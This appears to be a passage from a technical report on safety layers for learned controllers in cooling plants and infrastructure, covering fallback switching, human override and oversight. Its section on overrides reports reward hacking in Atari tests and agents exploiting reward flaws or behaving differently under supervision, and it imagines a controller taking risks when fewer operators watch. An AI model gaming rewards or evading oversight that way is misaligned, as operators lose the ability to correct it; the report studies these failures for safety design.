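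*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a longer forecast does not solve this problem in general. With a ten-minute forecast, the room in this example could still reach 27.3 °C. A fifteen-minute forecast would be enough for this chiller but not for one that takes 20 minutes to start. The monitor has to check whether the fallback controller can still recover, which cannot be determined from a forecast of the learned controller's behaviour.

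A monitor built on the recoverable set is safe, but it may switch far too often. If the room usually warms by only 0.04 °C a minute, the temperature peaks at about 26.1 °C after a takeover at 25.8 °C, so the learned controller could safely have continued. If the room often reaches 25.8 °C, the owner would be paying for a learned controller that rarely runs.

Miller and colleagues also point out that the learned controller may be able to recover from states where the fallback controller would fail. For example, it might cool the room at once with outdoor air, while the fallback controller uses only the chillers. The monitor must still rule out 26.5 °C, because nobody has verified that the learned controller would open the dampers in time.

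They propose training the switching rule itself by RL. The rule gets a reward whenever it uses the untrusted controller and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. The penalty is large enough that no later reward can make up for it. With a reward of 1 per step, their settings for a 400-step episode give a penalty of about 1,500. In 100 simulated trials of each task, they compared this rule with one that computes which states the untrusted controller could reach. Neither rule caused a safety violation.

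| Simulated task | Untrusted controller in use, learned rule | Untrusted controller in use, computed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft following a leader | 89% | 48% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 47% | 54% |

The learned rule was much less restrictive in three tasks and somewhat more restrictive in two. However, the proof of safety covers only the best possible switching rule, which training may not find, so a plant owner would have two learned components to check instead of one.

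Improving the fallback controller is a less risky way to give the learned controller more freedom. If the second chiller started in three minutes instead of eight, the threshold in the example would rise from 25.7 to 26.2 °C. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) switch among several fallback controllers for the same purpose on mobile robots. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) add a deadline for recovery, which they say existing design methods leave out. Without a deadline, a fallback controller could hold a room just under its temperature limit for hours and still count as safe.

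Switching conditions also exist for infrastructure, though the tests are in simulation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives them automatically for a microgrid with a voltage controller trained by RL. In a detailed real-time simulator, the microgrid stayed safe even under simulated attacks. The paper describes the conditions as not overly conservative.

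### Switching back and forth

With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth indefinitely. For example, the learned controller lets the room warm to 25.8 °C, the fallback controller cools it to 25.6 °C, and the learned controller takes over again and lets it warm. Each cycle may start and stop a chiller, which wears it out, and the switching can leave operators unsure which controller is in charge.

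Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RADICS*, studied switching from an RL controller to a fixed timer on a simulated two-by-two grid of streets with traffic lights. The RL controller had trained on 500 vehicles an hour arriving at each of eight entrances. A monitor switched to the timer when the average speed fell below 4 m/s. It returned control to the RL controller only when the speed was above 5 m/s and at least 60 seconds had passed. A second monitor simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic and switched earlier if it predicted a drop below 4 m/s.

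For five minutes in the middle of the test, arrivals at seven entrances fell to 100 vehicles an hour. The RL controller had not been trained for this lighter traffic, which ought to be easier to manage.

| Average speed, m/s | Familiar traffic | Unfamiliar traffic | Familiar traffic again | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| RL alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
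| RL with speed monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| RL with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

With the speed monitor alone, control still switched back and forth between the RL controller and the timer, because the monitor reinstated the RL controller each time the timer had restored the speed. The second monitor kept predicting poor results and left the timer running. Over the whole run, the full system was 5% faster than the timer.

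During the unfamiliar traffic, though, both monitored systems were slower than the timer alone, because the switch came only after the RL controller had begun to cause congestion. Wheatman and colleagues expect their method to do at least as well as the accepted controller in the worst case, but the results from these five minutes don't support that. They also limit the method to systems in which no single decision can cause total failure. The method is a reasonable way to enforce a minimum level of performance, but it is less suitable for enforcing a hard equipment limit.

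### Returning control to the learned controller

In the original Simplex work, the new controller stayed off after a switch until a person re-enabled it. This rule is easy to understand and may be the best one for the first days, but a brief fault on a Friday evening could lose a weekend of savings.

Phan and colleagues' monitor returns control to the learned controller automatically, but under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for several steps and hand back control only if no new switch would follow, or it can wait until the plant is well clear of the switching boundary. Their simulated rover uses the second rule. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s it needs 0.2 m to brake, and with safety margins the fallback controller must take over once an obstacle is within 0.41 m. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest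 obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed.

In the server room, returning control to the learned controller at 24.7 °C would leave at least 15 minutes before the next takeover. In that time, the room could warm by 0.5 °C every five minutes to 26.2 °C, where the fallback controller can still keep it within the limit. Waiting until the room cools to 24.2 °C would add five minutes before the next takeover but keep the learned controller out of use for longer.

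If the learned controller has not changed, it may repeat the mistake that led to the switch. Neural Simplex therefore retrains it while the fallback controller runs the plant. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action that is simulated but not carried out. Training penalises the action if the simulation predicts that it would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set.

The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs and was in charge for about 71,000 steps, each of which gave one training update. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, it would have needed the fallback controller in 8 runs, down from 100, and it reached its target in 970, up from 865. The improvement was not steady, since the average return was slightly lower after 20,000 updates than before retraining.

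They also tested a simulated insulin pump, whose fallback controller stops the insulin. They deliberately undertrained the learned controller, which proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. A test on an inverted pendulum supports the use of penalties. A learner trained only on the safe replacement actions still proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while one penalised for such proposals never did.

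Retraining needs a simulation that is accurate near the limits, where data from the real plant are scarcest. It also changes the controller between handovers, so a frozen policy with a cautious rule for returning control to it seems preferable in the first weeks.

### Jumps and untested takeovers

Even a well-timed switch can disturb the plant. If the learned controller is running chilled water at 8.5 °C and the fallback controller's rules call for 7.0 °C, an immediate change would load the chillers abruptly. Lowering the temperature in three steps of 0.5 °C is gentler, but the last step comes ten minutes after the first. If the room gets no extra cooling until then, the switching threshold in the earlier example has to fall by another 1.0 °C, to 24.7 °C.

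A conventional loop can also make its valve jump when it takes over, if it has been running without control of the valve. Its integral term keeps adding up an error that the loop cannot correct. With an error of 0.5 °C and a gain of one percentage point of valve opening per degree-minute, the loop's output drifts by 60 points in two hours. Engineers prevent this by making the waiting loop track the valve's actual position, so that it starts from there.

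Sha and colleagues switch controllers in stages. The new controller first receives live measurements, but its outputs are not used until they have settled, when it takes over. This works well for a planned return to the learned controller, but in an emergency there is no time to wait, so the fallback controller must already be running and up to date.

The fallback controller may also be unable to recover from states that only the learned controller creates. Suppose the fallback is the previous controller, which always kept a cold-water store nearly full, while the learned controller empties the store every afternoon to save energy. If the learned controller fails at 16:00, the fallback takes over with an empty store, a situation that does not appear in its years of operating records.

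Wheatman and colleagues argue that an accepted controller can serve as the fallback even without a proof of safety, since the combined system would fail no more often than the existing one. The argument is attractive for plants, because few of their existing controllers come with proofs. But it holds only if the existing controller takes over in states like those it normally operates in. An owner could start by keeping the learned controller within those states, then widen the range after planned handovers have shown that the existing controller recovers. As with the aircraft, the learned controller's range would then depend on the states from which the fallback can recover.

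### When the model behind the switch is wrong

The threshold of 25.7 °C depends on the assumption that the room never warms by more than 0.1 °C a minute. A monitor can check this as the plant runs. If the temperature rises from 25.0 to 25.8 °C in five minutes, the room is warming by 0.16 °C a minute and the assumption is false. Switching immediately would still let the room reach almost 27.1 °C, so the check needs its own margin.

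Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, build such a check into a method with a formal proof, called justified speculative control. A controller monitor, CM, determines whether an action is among those that a verified controller could take. A model monitor, MM, determines whether the last change in the plant agrees with the model. The learner may choose from

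$$A_t=\begin{cases}\{a:\ CM(a,s_t)\} & \text{if } MM(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t)\text{ is true}\\ \text{all actions} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The theorem guarantees that every state the learner reaches is safe, both during and after training, if a computer-checked proof shows that the verified controller keeps the model safe and the real system behaves as the model allows. This holds for any learning algorithm. Unlike in Simplex, the trusted part is a set of permitted actions, and the learner looks for the best among them.

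Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. After 1,000 training steps, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting positions. The ordinary RL policy crashed from 10,644 of them and the guarded policy from none. But the guarded car fell behind and lost the leader in 12,559 cases and followed it properly in only 289. After 100,000 steps, it followed properly in 473 cases, which is still under 4%. The proof only rules out collisions, so it also holds for a policy that brakes too much.

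Another test departed from the model by randomly shifting the car's relative position on 5% of steps. The guarded version then crashed from between three and seven starting positions, depending on the amount of training, while ordinary RL crashed from more than 10,000. These small departures from the model did little harm, though the theorem no longer applied.

Once the model monitor detects a mismatch, the method allows every action, much like the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, so a cooling plant would again need a fallback controller. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) includes one that can tolerate a class of physical faults. The system switches to it when an uncertainty monitor triggers the change or when the state leaves its permitted range.

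### Google's data centres

Google's cooling system is the best-known case of a learned controller with a conventional fallback. It began as a recommendation system, which Evans and Gao announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016). Operators decided whether to apply each recommendation, but they found this too much work, so Google let the software act directly. By August 2018 it was managing the cooling of several data centres on its own, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

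*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system in which neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predict the effects of possible actions and select those that should use the least energy within the constraints. Gamble and Gao do not call this RL, but the safety problem is the same.

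Google's AI system has eight safety mechanisms, two of which screen each action. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence, and the rest must pass two checks, one against the operators' list of constraints and one in the local control system. During operation, Google monitors the constraints continuously and keeps the cloud software in constant communication with the plant. If the AI system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules and heuristics take over when the plant leaves AI control, and an operator can override the system at any time.

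As described, the automatic switch happens after a constraint is violated. That would be too late for a hard physical limit, unless the constraint is set far enough inside the limit to leave time for recovery. Google may have had such a margin, because it deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that this reduced the possible savings, and expected to widen the range as the technology matured. They don't give the range or its distance from the equipment's limits, and they don't define the neutral state.

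Cooling efficiency, measured as the power used per ton of cooling (kW/ton), was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30% better nine months later. This measure doesn't depend directly on how much cooling the servers need. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to growth in the training data from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. The season may also have contributed, since an operator recalled that the system learned to take advantage of winter weather. A historical baseline is a weaker comparison than the alternating days in the later trials with Trane.

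The launch figure is also not a true first-day result, because Google started with years of data from its own sites, which few other owners have. A single plant recording one example every five minutes would need more than a century to collect 12 million.

The post gives no rates for automatic failover, operator override or rejected actions, and does not describe how the plant behaved after a handover. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of the data was still unpublished. The missing rates also affect how to interpret the savings. If the conventional rules ran the plant for a quarter of the time and saved nothing, an average saving of 30% would mean 40% while the AI system was running the plant. Luo and colleagues later disclosed much more about constraints, faults and handovers, but for the chillers at the Trane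 sites, not for Google's data centres.

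## Human override: blocking actions and taking over the plant

A switching monitor can only respond to problems that engineers foresaw when they designed it. Human override has to cover the rest, and it involves two different jobs. While the controller learns, a person can check every proposed action and block the dangerous ones. Once the plant runs routinely, an operator supervises it alongside other work and has to notice problems without being prompted.

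### Blocking dangerous actions during learning

Facility managers in the Google and Trane trials could recognise problems that they had never written down as limits. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method that relies on this ability instead of written limits. A person reviews each action the learner proposes before it takes effect. If the person would not accept the action under any circumstances, they substitute a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty in place of its reward.

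The software stores each proposal with the person's verdict, and a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the verdicts. Engineers set its threshold to miss as few dangerous actions as possible, even though it then blocks some harmless ones. When the Blocker performs well on examples it was not trained on, it permanently replaces the person.

Saunders and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, choosing an outcome in each to count as a catastrophe. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, then the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

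| Game | Outcome counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with human and Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

In Road Runner, the learner could earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where points were easier to earn. An early Blocker prevented most deaths until the learner had played about 16 million frames. The learner then found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. The Blocker probably failed there because the corner looked different from the rest of the game. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in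 the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A cooling plant could create a similar incentive, because warmer water saves energy. If a learned Blocker wrongly accepts some warm setpoint, the learner can increase its reward by finding and using it.

For comparison, another learner received large penalties for catastrophes but was not blocked from causing them, and it never stopped. In Pong, even the protected learner went on proposing a catastrophic action about once every 80 episodes after it had mastered the game, apparently because the network had forgotten what it had learned from the penalties. Its probability of choosing such an action varied from as low as one in a billion to 30%. The proposals stopped only when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning and made the policy always take its most probable action. This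 is another reason to freeze a policy that works, and to keep the safety layer in place for as long as the policy learns.

### How much labour the method needs

The person's total working time is

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t<sub>human</sub> is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives just over four hours. The ratio was low because an untrained learner constantly tried to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had started with that skill, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of labelling.

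Suppose a plant needs 1,000 catastrophic examples, one observation in 1,000 is catastrophic, and each label takes one second. Labelling the required million observations takes 278 hours, which a plant owner could afford. But a plant that makes a decision every five minutes needs 9.5 years to produce that many observations. Someone would have to be available throughout, since a catastrophic proposal could come at any step, and a person who missed 1% of them would let ten through. With a better starting policy, under which only one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, collecting the examples would take 95 years.

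Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would not scale, and suggested several ways to reduce the labour. One is to train a learner in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. If half the observations are then catastrophic, collecting 1,000 catastrophic examples takes 2,000 labels, or 33 minutes. However, the Blocker then learns about danger from the simulator, including any errors in it.

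Another suggestion is to ask the person only about states that are unfamiliar or close to danger. The software can hold back a doubtful action until someone has judged it, which suits a slow plant. If 2% of decisions qualify, a plant with 288 decisions a day generates about six questions a day. The rule that selects the questions then becomes safety-critical, because it must not miss any new kind of danger.

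The Atari tests also included only catastrophes that the player could avoid at the last moment. If a controller stops a chiller that must then stay off for 15 minutes, the harm comes when it is too late to prevent it. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by combining learned Blockers with a learned model of the system. Before each action, the software simulates several steps under the current policy, and four Blockers estimate the danger of each simulated state. If the predicted probabilities of catastrophe over the next three steps are 1%, 5% and 40%, and the threshold is 20%, the software blocks the current action. An MPC controller then finds a replacement that avoids the danger.

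Xu and colleagues report fewer catastrophes and faster learning on five simulated tasks than with the methods they used for comparison. Their approach also lets the Blockers learn from existing logs or written constraints, which could save much of a person's time. On a plant's first day, though, the learned model would have been trained on little data.

### What the learner learns from an override

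Every override also produces data for the learner. Suppose the controller lets the chilled water warm up each afternoon, and an operator who finds this odd takes over and cools it hard. The log then records high energy use after the controller's plan, so the learner may abandon a good plan because of the operator's habit.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this bias with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors. Deleting the interrupted periods from the record can introduce another bias. For example, if operators mostly intervene on hot days, the remaining data will contain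 too few hot days.

Whether the learner absorbs the bias depends on its update rule. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action a′ that actually came next:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose a step has a reward of −10. The best action in the next state has a value of −100, but the operator takes one with a value of −130. With γ = 0.98, Q-learning's new estimate is −10 − 98 = −108, while Sarsa's is −10 − 127.4 = −137.4. If another plan has a value of −120, a controller trained with Sarsa learns to choose it and avoid the state in which the operator intervenes, while one trained with Q-learning keeps the original plan.

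Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that despite repeated interruptions it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so with a small change to its update, which has to use an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the operator's action.

The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always blocks the same action in the same state would prevent this. The analysis therefore allows the system to ignore some stop commands, but fewer as learning goes on. In one version, it obeys with probability 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state. With c = 1, it still ignores 10% of commands after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017),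 which extends the theory to several learners at once, also lets the probability of interruption reach one only in the limit. No plant owner should accept a stop button that works nine times out of ten. If the button always works, the guarantee no longer covers states where operators always intervene, but that loss seems acceptable.

How an algorithm reacts to interventions depends on the quantity it ends up optimising. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) instead attributes the difference to whether the algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is wrong, since the corrected version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interventions.

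The test used a task whose reward contains a flaw. The learner can do the task in a simulation or for real. In the simulation, it earns 0 for doing the task as intended and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In the real task, it earns 2 for doing the task as intended and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before the real task starts, a supervisor runs the policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor cancels the real task and the learner receives −3.

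| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and corrected Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor cancels | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it if sent there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward, so the supervisor is just one more influence on the score. The outcome was the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring Q-learner arguably the best of these, because its behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. In a plant, an algorithm that maximises total reward could learn to use risky setpoints mainly at night, when fewer operators intervene,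 as long as its inputs include the time of day.

A learner that ignores overrides will propose the same afternoon setpoint every day, and the operator will have to block it each time. Whether the learner should take an override into account depends on why the operator intervened. It should disregard a takeover for maintenance, but it should get a penalty if the operator took over because its action was dangerous, as in the Atari experiments. An override button could prompt the operator to record the reason, although in an emergency this should wait.

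### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

An operator who supervises a running plant from outside the normal chain of decisions is "on the loop", in the terms of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026). A person is "in the loop" if no action can go ahead without them, as when Google's operators still had to approve each cooling recommendation. Approving all 288 recommendations a day soon becomes routine and then provides no real oversight.

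An operator on the loop has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and carry it out, and then the equipment needs time to respond. In a server room at temperature T that warms at a rate w, the override succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{plant}}\le\frac{T_{\max}-T}{w}$$

The server room from the switching example has a limit of 27 °C and a second chiller that needs 8 minutes to deliver cold water. An alarm sounds at 25 °C. If the operator takes 5 minutes to notice it, 10 to work out whether a sensor, a chiller or the learned controller is at fault, 2 to decide and 1 to act, the whole response takes 18 minutes.

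| | Server room, usual warming (0.04 °C a minute) | Server room, fastest warming (0.1 °C a minute) | Short circuit on a power line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | About 0.1 seconds |
| Equipment response | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | Most of that time |
| Left for the operator | 42 minutes | 12 minutes | Practically none |
| Outcome | Override succeeds | Room reaches 27.6 °C | Only automatic protection can help |

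Setting the alarm at 24 °C would give the operator another ten minutes in the fast case, enough to succeed with four minutes to spare. But the alarm would also sound more often when nothing was wrong, and operators would learn to take it less seriously.

Training would not help with the short circuit, because relays and circuit breakers have to clear such a fault before an operator could see it. Saunders and colleagues take 0.1 seconds as the least time a person needs to process one observation, and the average in Pong was 0.8 seconds.

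In the simulated microgrid described earlier, a generator needs three minutes to warm up. If an operator starts it only when supply falls short, the battery has to cover the shortfall for at least three minutes. If the battery cannot, the operator has to start the generator before the shortage, which requires a forecast as well as an alarm.

### What long monitoring does to operators

Ten minutes for a diagnosis may be optimistic. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from an automatic controller doesn't get this time to prepare. If the diagnosis in the server room took 15 minutes, the whole sequence would last 31 minutes, and in the fast case even the earlier alarm would come a minute too late.

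Bainbridge mainly argues that automation removes the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the parts that engineers could not automate. Operators then have to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. She cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The server room's controller makes a decision every five minutes, so half an hour covers six of the 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift.

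She also describes how manual skills decline without use, so that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may no longer be good at manual control. Taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, as a heat exchanger fouls, the controller opens the water valve a little further each week and the room stays at the right temperature. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise.

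Over-reliance is a separate problem, and it gets worse when the controller performs well. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a computer-based simulator while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed. People detected the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but a control-room operator nearly always has other tasks. Varying the reliability isn't a practical remedy either, because no owner would deliberately make a controller unreliable to keep operators alert.

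Recent studies of people who oversee AI systems are consistent with this, though the tasks were very different from control-room work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. A plant operator could work similarly if the screen highlighted decisions where the safety layer had intervened or the learned controller had differed most from the incumbent controller.

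Faas, Dargasz and colleagues then followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but no change to the interface removed their doubt about whether their corrections mattered. A study of eight tutors reviewing chats at their own pace is weak evidence about operators of a chiller plant. But operators could easily have the same doubt, because the effect of an override may take an hour to appear and the weather may have changed by then.

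With a new controller, these problems arise at different times. In the first weeks, operators still have the skills they used with the old controller, and they are probably watching closely because they don't yet trust the new one, but they don't know how it behaves. A year later, they know how it behaves but may no longer be able to run the plant well themselves. Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025) reports that RL Core, a company that applies RL to water treatment, counts it as a benefit that operators can spend less time fine-tuning the plant. This saves time, but fine-tuning also keeps operators in practice. The company and the operators together set hard limits on quantities such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds, and the operators keep control of the plant. The company reports efficiency gains of 10 to 20% in some projects but gives no figures on how often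 operators intervened or how well the interventions worked.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines human oversight as effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator on a night shift at a cooling plant could lack any of these.

A takeover button gives the operator causal power, the ability to change the outcome, only if the plant can still respond. If the learned controller stopped a chiller a minute ago and the chiller must stay off for 15 minutes, the operator can take over but can't restart that chiller for another 14 minutes.

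Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. An operator whose screen shows only the final setpoint, not the policy's original output, lacks part of this knowledge. Displaying all the intermediate values would help, and so would an independent thermometer in the room.

Self-control here means command over one's own actions. An operator who is exhausted or facing forty alarms at once may lack it, and an operator without it often loses knowledge and causal power too. Fitting intentions mean that the operator is willing to do what the role requires. A bonus for energy savings could discourage a justified override, as could a manager who demands an explanation for every takeover. An operator who resents the new controller might switch it off for a minor reason, which is safe but defeats the controller's purpose.

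All four conditions have to hold at the same time, so small weaknesses add up. If each holds 90% of the time and they fail independently, all four hold only 66% of the time. That figure would be somewhat higher if the failures tended to occur together, as they might when fatigue causes several of them.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of a simulated oversight task that ended in a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between their actions and the crash. An operator who can take over the plant only when it is too late to prevent harm is in much the same position, even if their job description gives them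 control.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which specialists review results over many decisions and then retrain or redesign the system. The fouled heat exchanger shows why a plant needs both. An operator would hardly notice the fouling during a single shift, but an engineer who plotted the valve position over three months would see it at once.

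### When an override attempt is worth making

An override can fail even when the operator decides correctly, for instance because a command arrives late or another part of the software takes priority. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, include this in a mathematical model in which a person and an automatic controller share the goal of keeping total cost low. Let v<sub>A</sub> be the expected future cost if the automatic controller stays in charge, v<sub>H</sub> the cost if the person takes over, h the cost of an attempt, and p the probability that it succeeds. An attempt is worthwhile if

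$$p\,v_H+(1-p)\,v_A+h\le v_A\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v_A-v_H\ge\frac{h}{p}$$

Suppose the attention and disturbance involved in an attempt are equivalent to losing 100 kWh. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, one is worthwhile when human control would save at least 111 kWh. The saving must be at least 200 kWh at a 50% success rate and 1,000 kWh at 10%.

The controller can also agree to hand over. The transfer then always succeeds but uses additional energy, say 50 kWh. With a success rate of 90%, the operator should override without the controller's agreement if the saving is between 111 and 500 kWh. Above 500 kWh, an agreed handover is better because the certainty of success outweighs the extra energy use. With a success rate of 50%, overriding without agreement is never the best option, and an agreed handover is worthwhile from 150 kWh upwards.

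In Banik and Hovakimyan's numerical example, overriding alone cannot be optimal if the success rate is below 63.6%. It first becomes optimal at about 68%, and at 90% it is the best choice in 32 of 40 steps. In a second example, a simulated car, the best switching policy reduced the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with permanent automatic control. Permanent human control reduced it by about 18%, because the example assumes that the person steers better than the automatic controller. For routine operation of a cooling plant, the opposite assumption may be more realistic.

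The model involves no human participants and treats the success rate as known, whereas a plant owner would have to estimate it from real interventions. It also starts after the person has decided to intervene. If the operator notices only half of all problems, the benefit of an override is halved again. The most useful practical lesson is that an agreed handover spares the operator from having to notice the problem, provided the controller requests it in time, for example because its predictions have become uncertain. But a controller that has failed in an unforeseen way may not send a request, which leaves only the unilateral override.

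### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its decisions, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

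These duties apply to infrastructure when an AI system serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned monitor that protects a waterworks against dangerous pressure would clearly qualify. A controller that only chooses economical setpoints for an office building's chillers probably would not. A district-heating controller is harder to classify, because the Act's general definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property.

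The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

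Of the four conditions, Article 14 mainly addresses knowledge and causal power. It sets no response time or minimum success rate, so a plant could have every required function and still leave its operator only 12 minutes for an 18-minute job. The halt in a safe state also needs careful design. In a server room, the stop button has to start the fallback controller because the cooling must keep running.

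### The last resort for unforeseen faults

The best argument for override is that people have information and options that no safety layer has. A faulty temperature sensor gives the wrong reading to every safety layer that relies on it, but an operator may still notice that the room feels hot, or compare the reading with a gauge on the wall. People can also take actions that aren't available to any controller, such as closing a valve by hand, sending a contractor out of the machine room or asking a data centre's customers to reduce their load.

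Human override does not require great speed or constant attention, and it suits slow plants particularly well. If a building takes four hours to overheat, an operator has time to walk to the plant room and look. Removing the override would save little and would leave nobody able to respond to the first fault the designers had not foreseen.

Human override can be worth attempting even when it is too unreliable to count on in a safety calculation. Suppose an unforeseen fault would cause a loss equivalent to 10,000 kWh, and an attempt to prevent it takes 100 kWh and succeeds 10% of the time. The attempt is worth making because it saves 1,000 kWh on average. But the loss still occurs nine times out of ten, so an owner who had assumed a 90% success rate would have underestimated the number of losses by a factor of nine.

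The success rate is also likely to be lowest when the owner most needs the override to work. Unforeseen faults are rare, so operators have no practice with them, and a long quiet period beforehand makes operators less attentive. A single failure may disable both the screen and the controller. An operator can also make things worse by overriding a correct action or by taking over a plant in an unfamiliar state, such as when the learned controller has just emptied the cold-water store.

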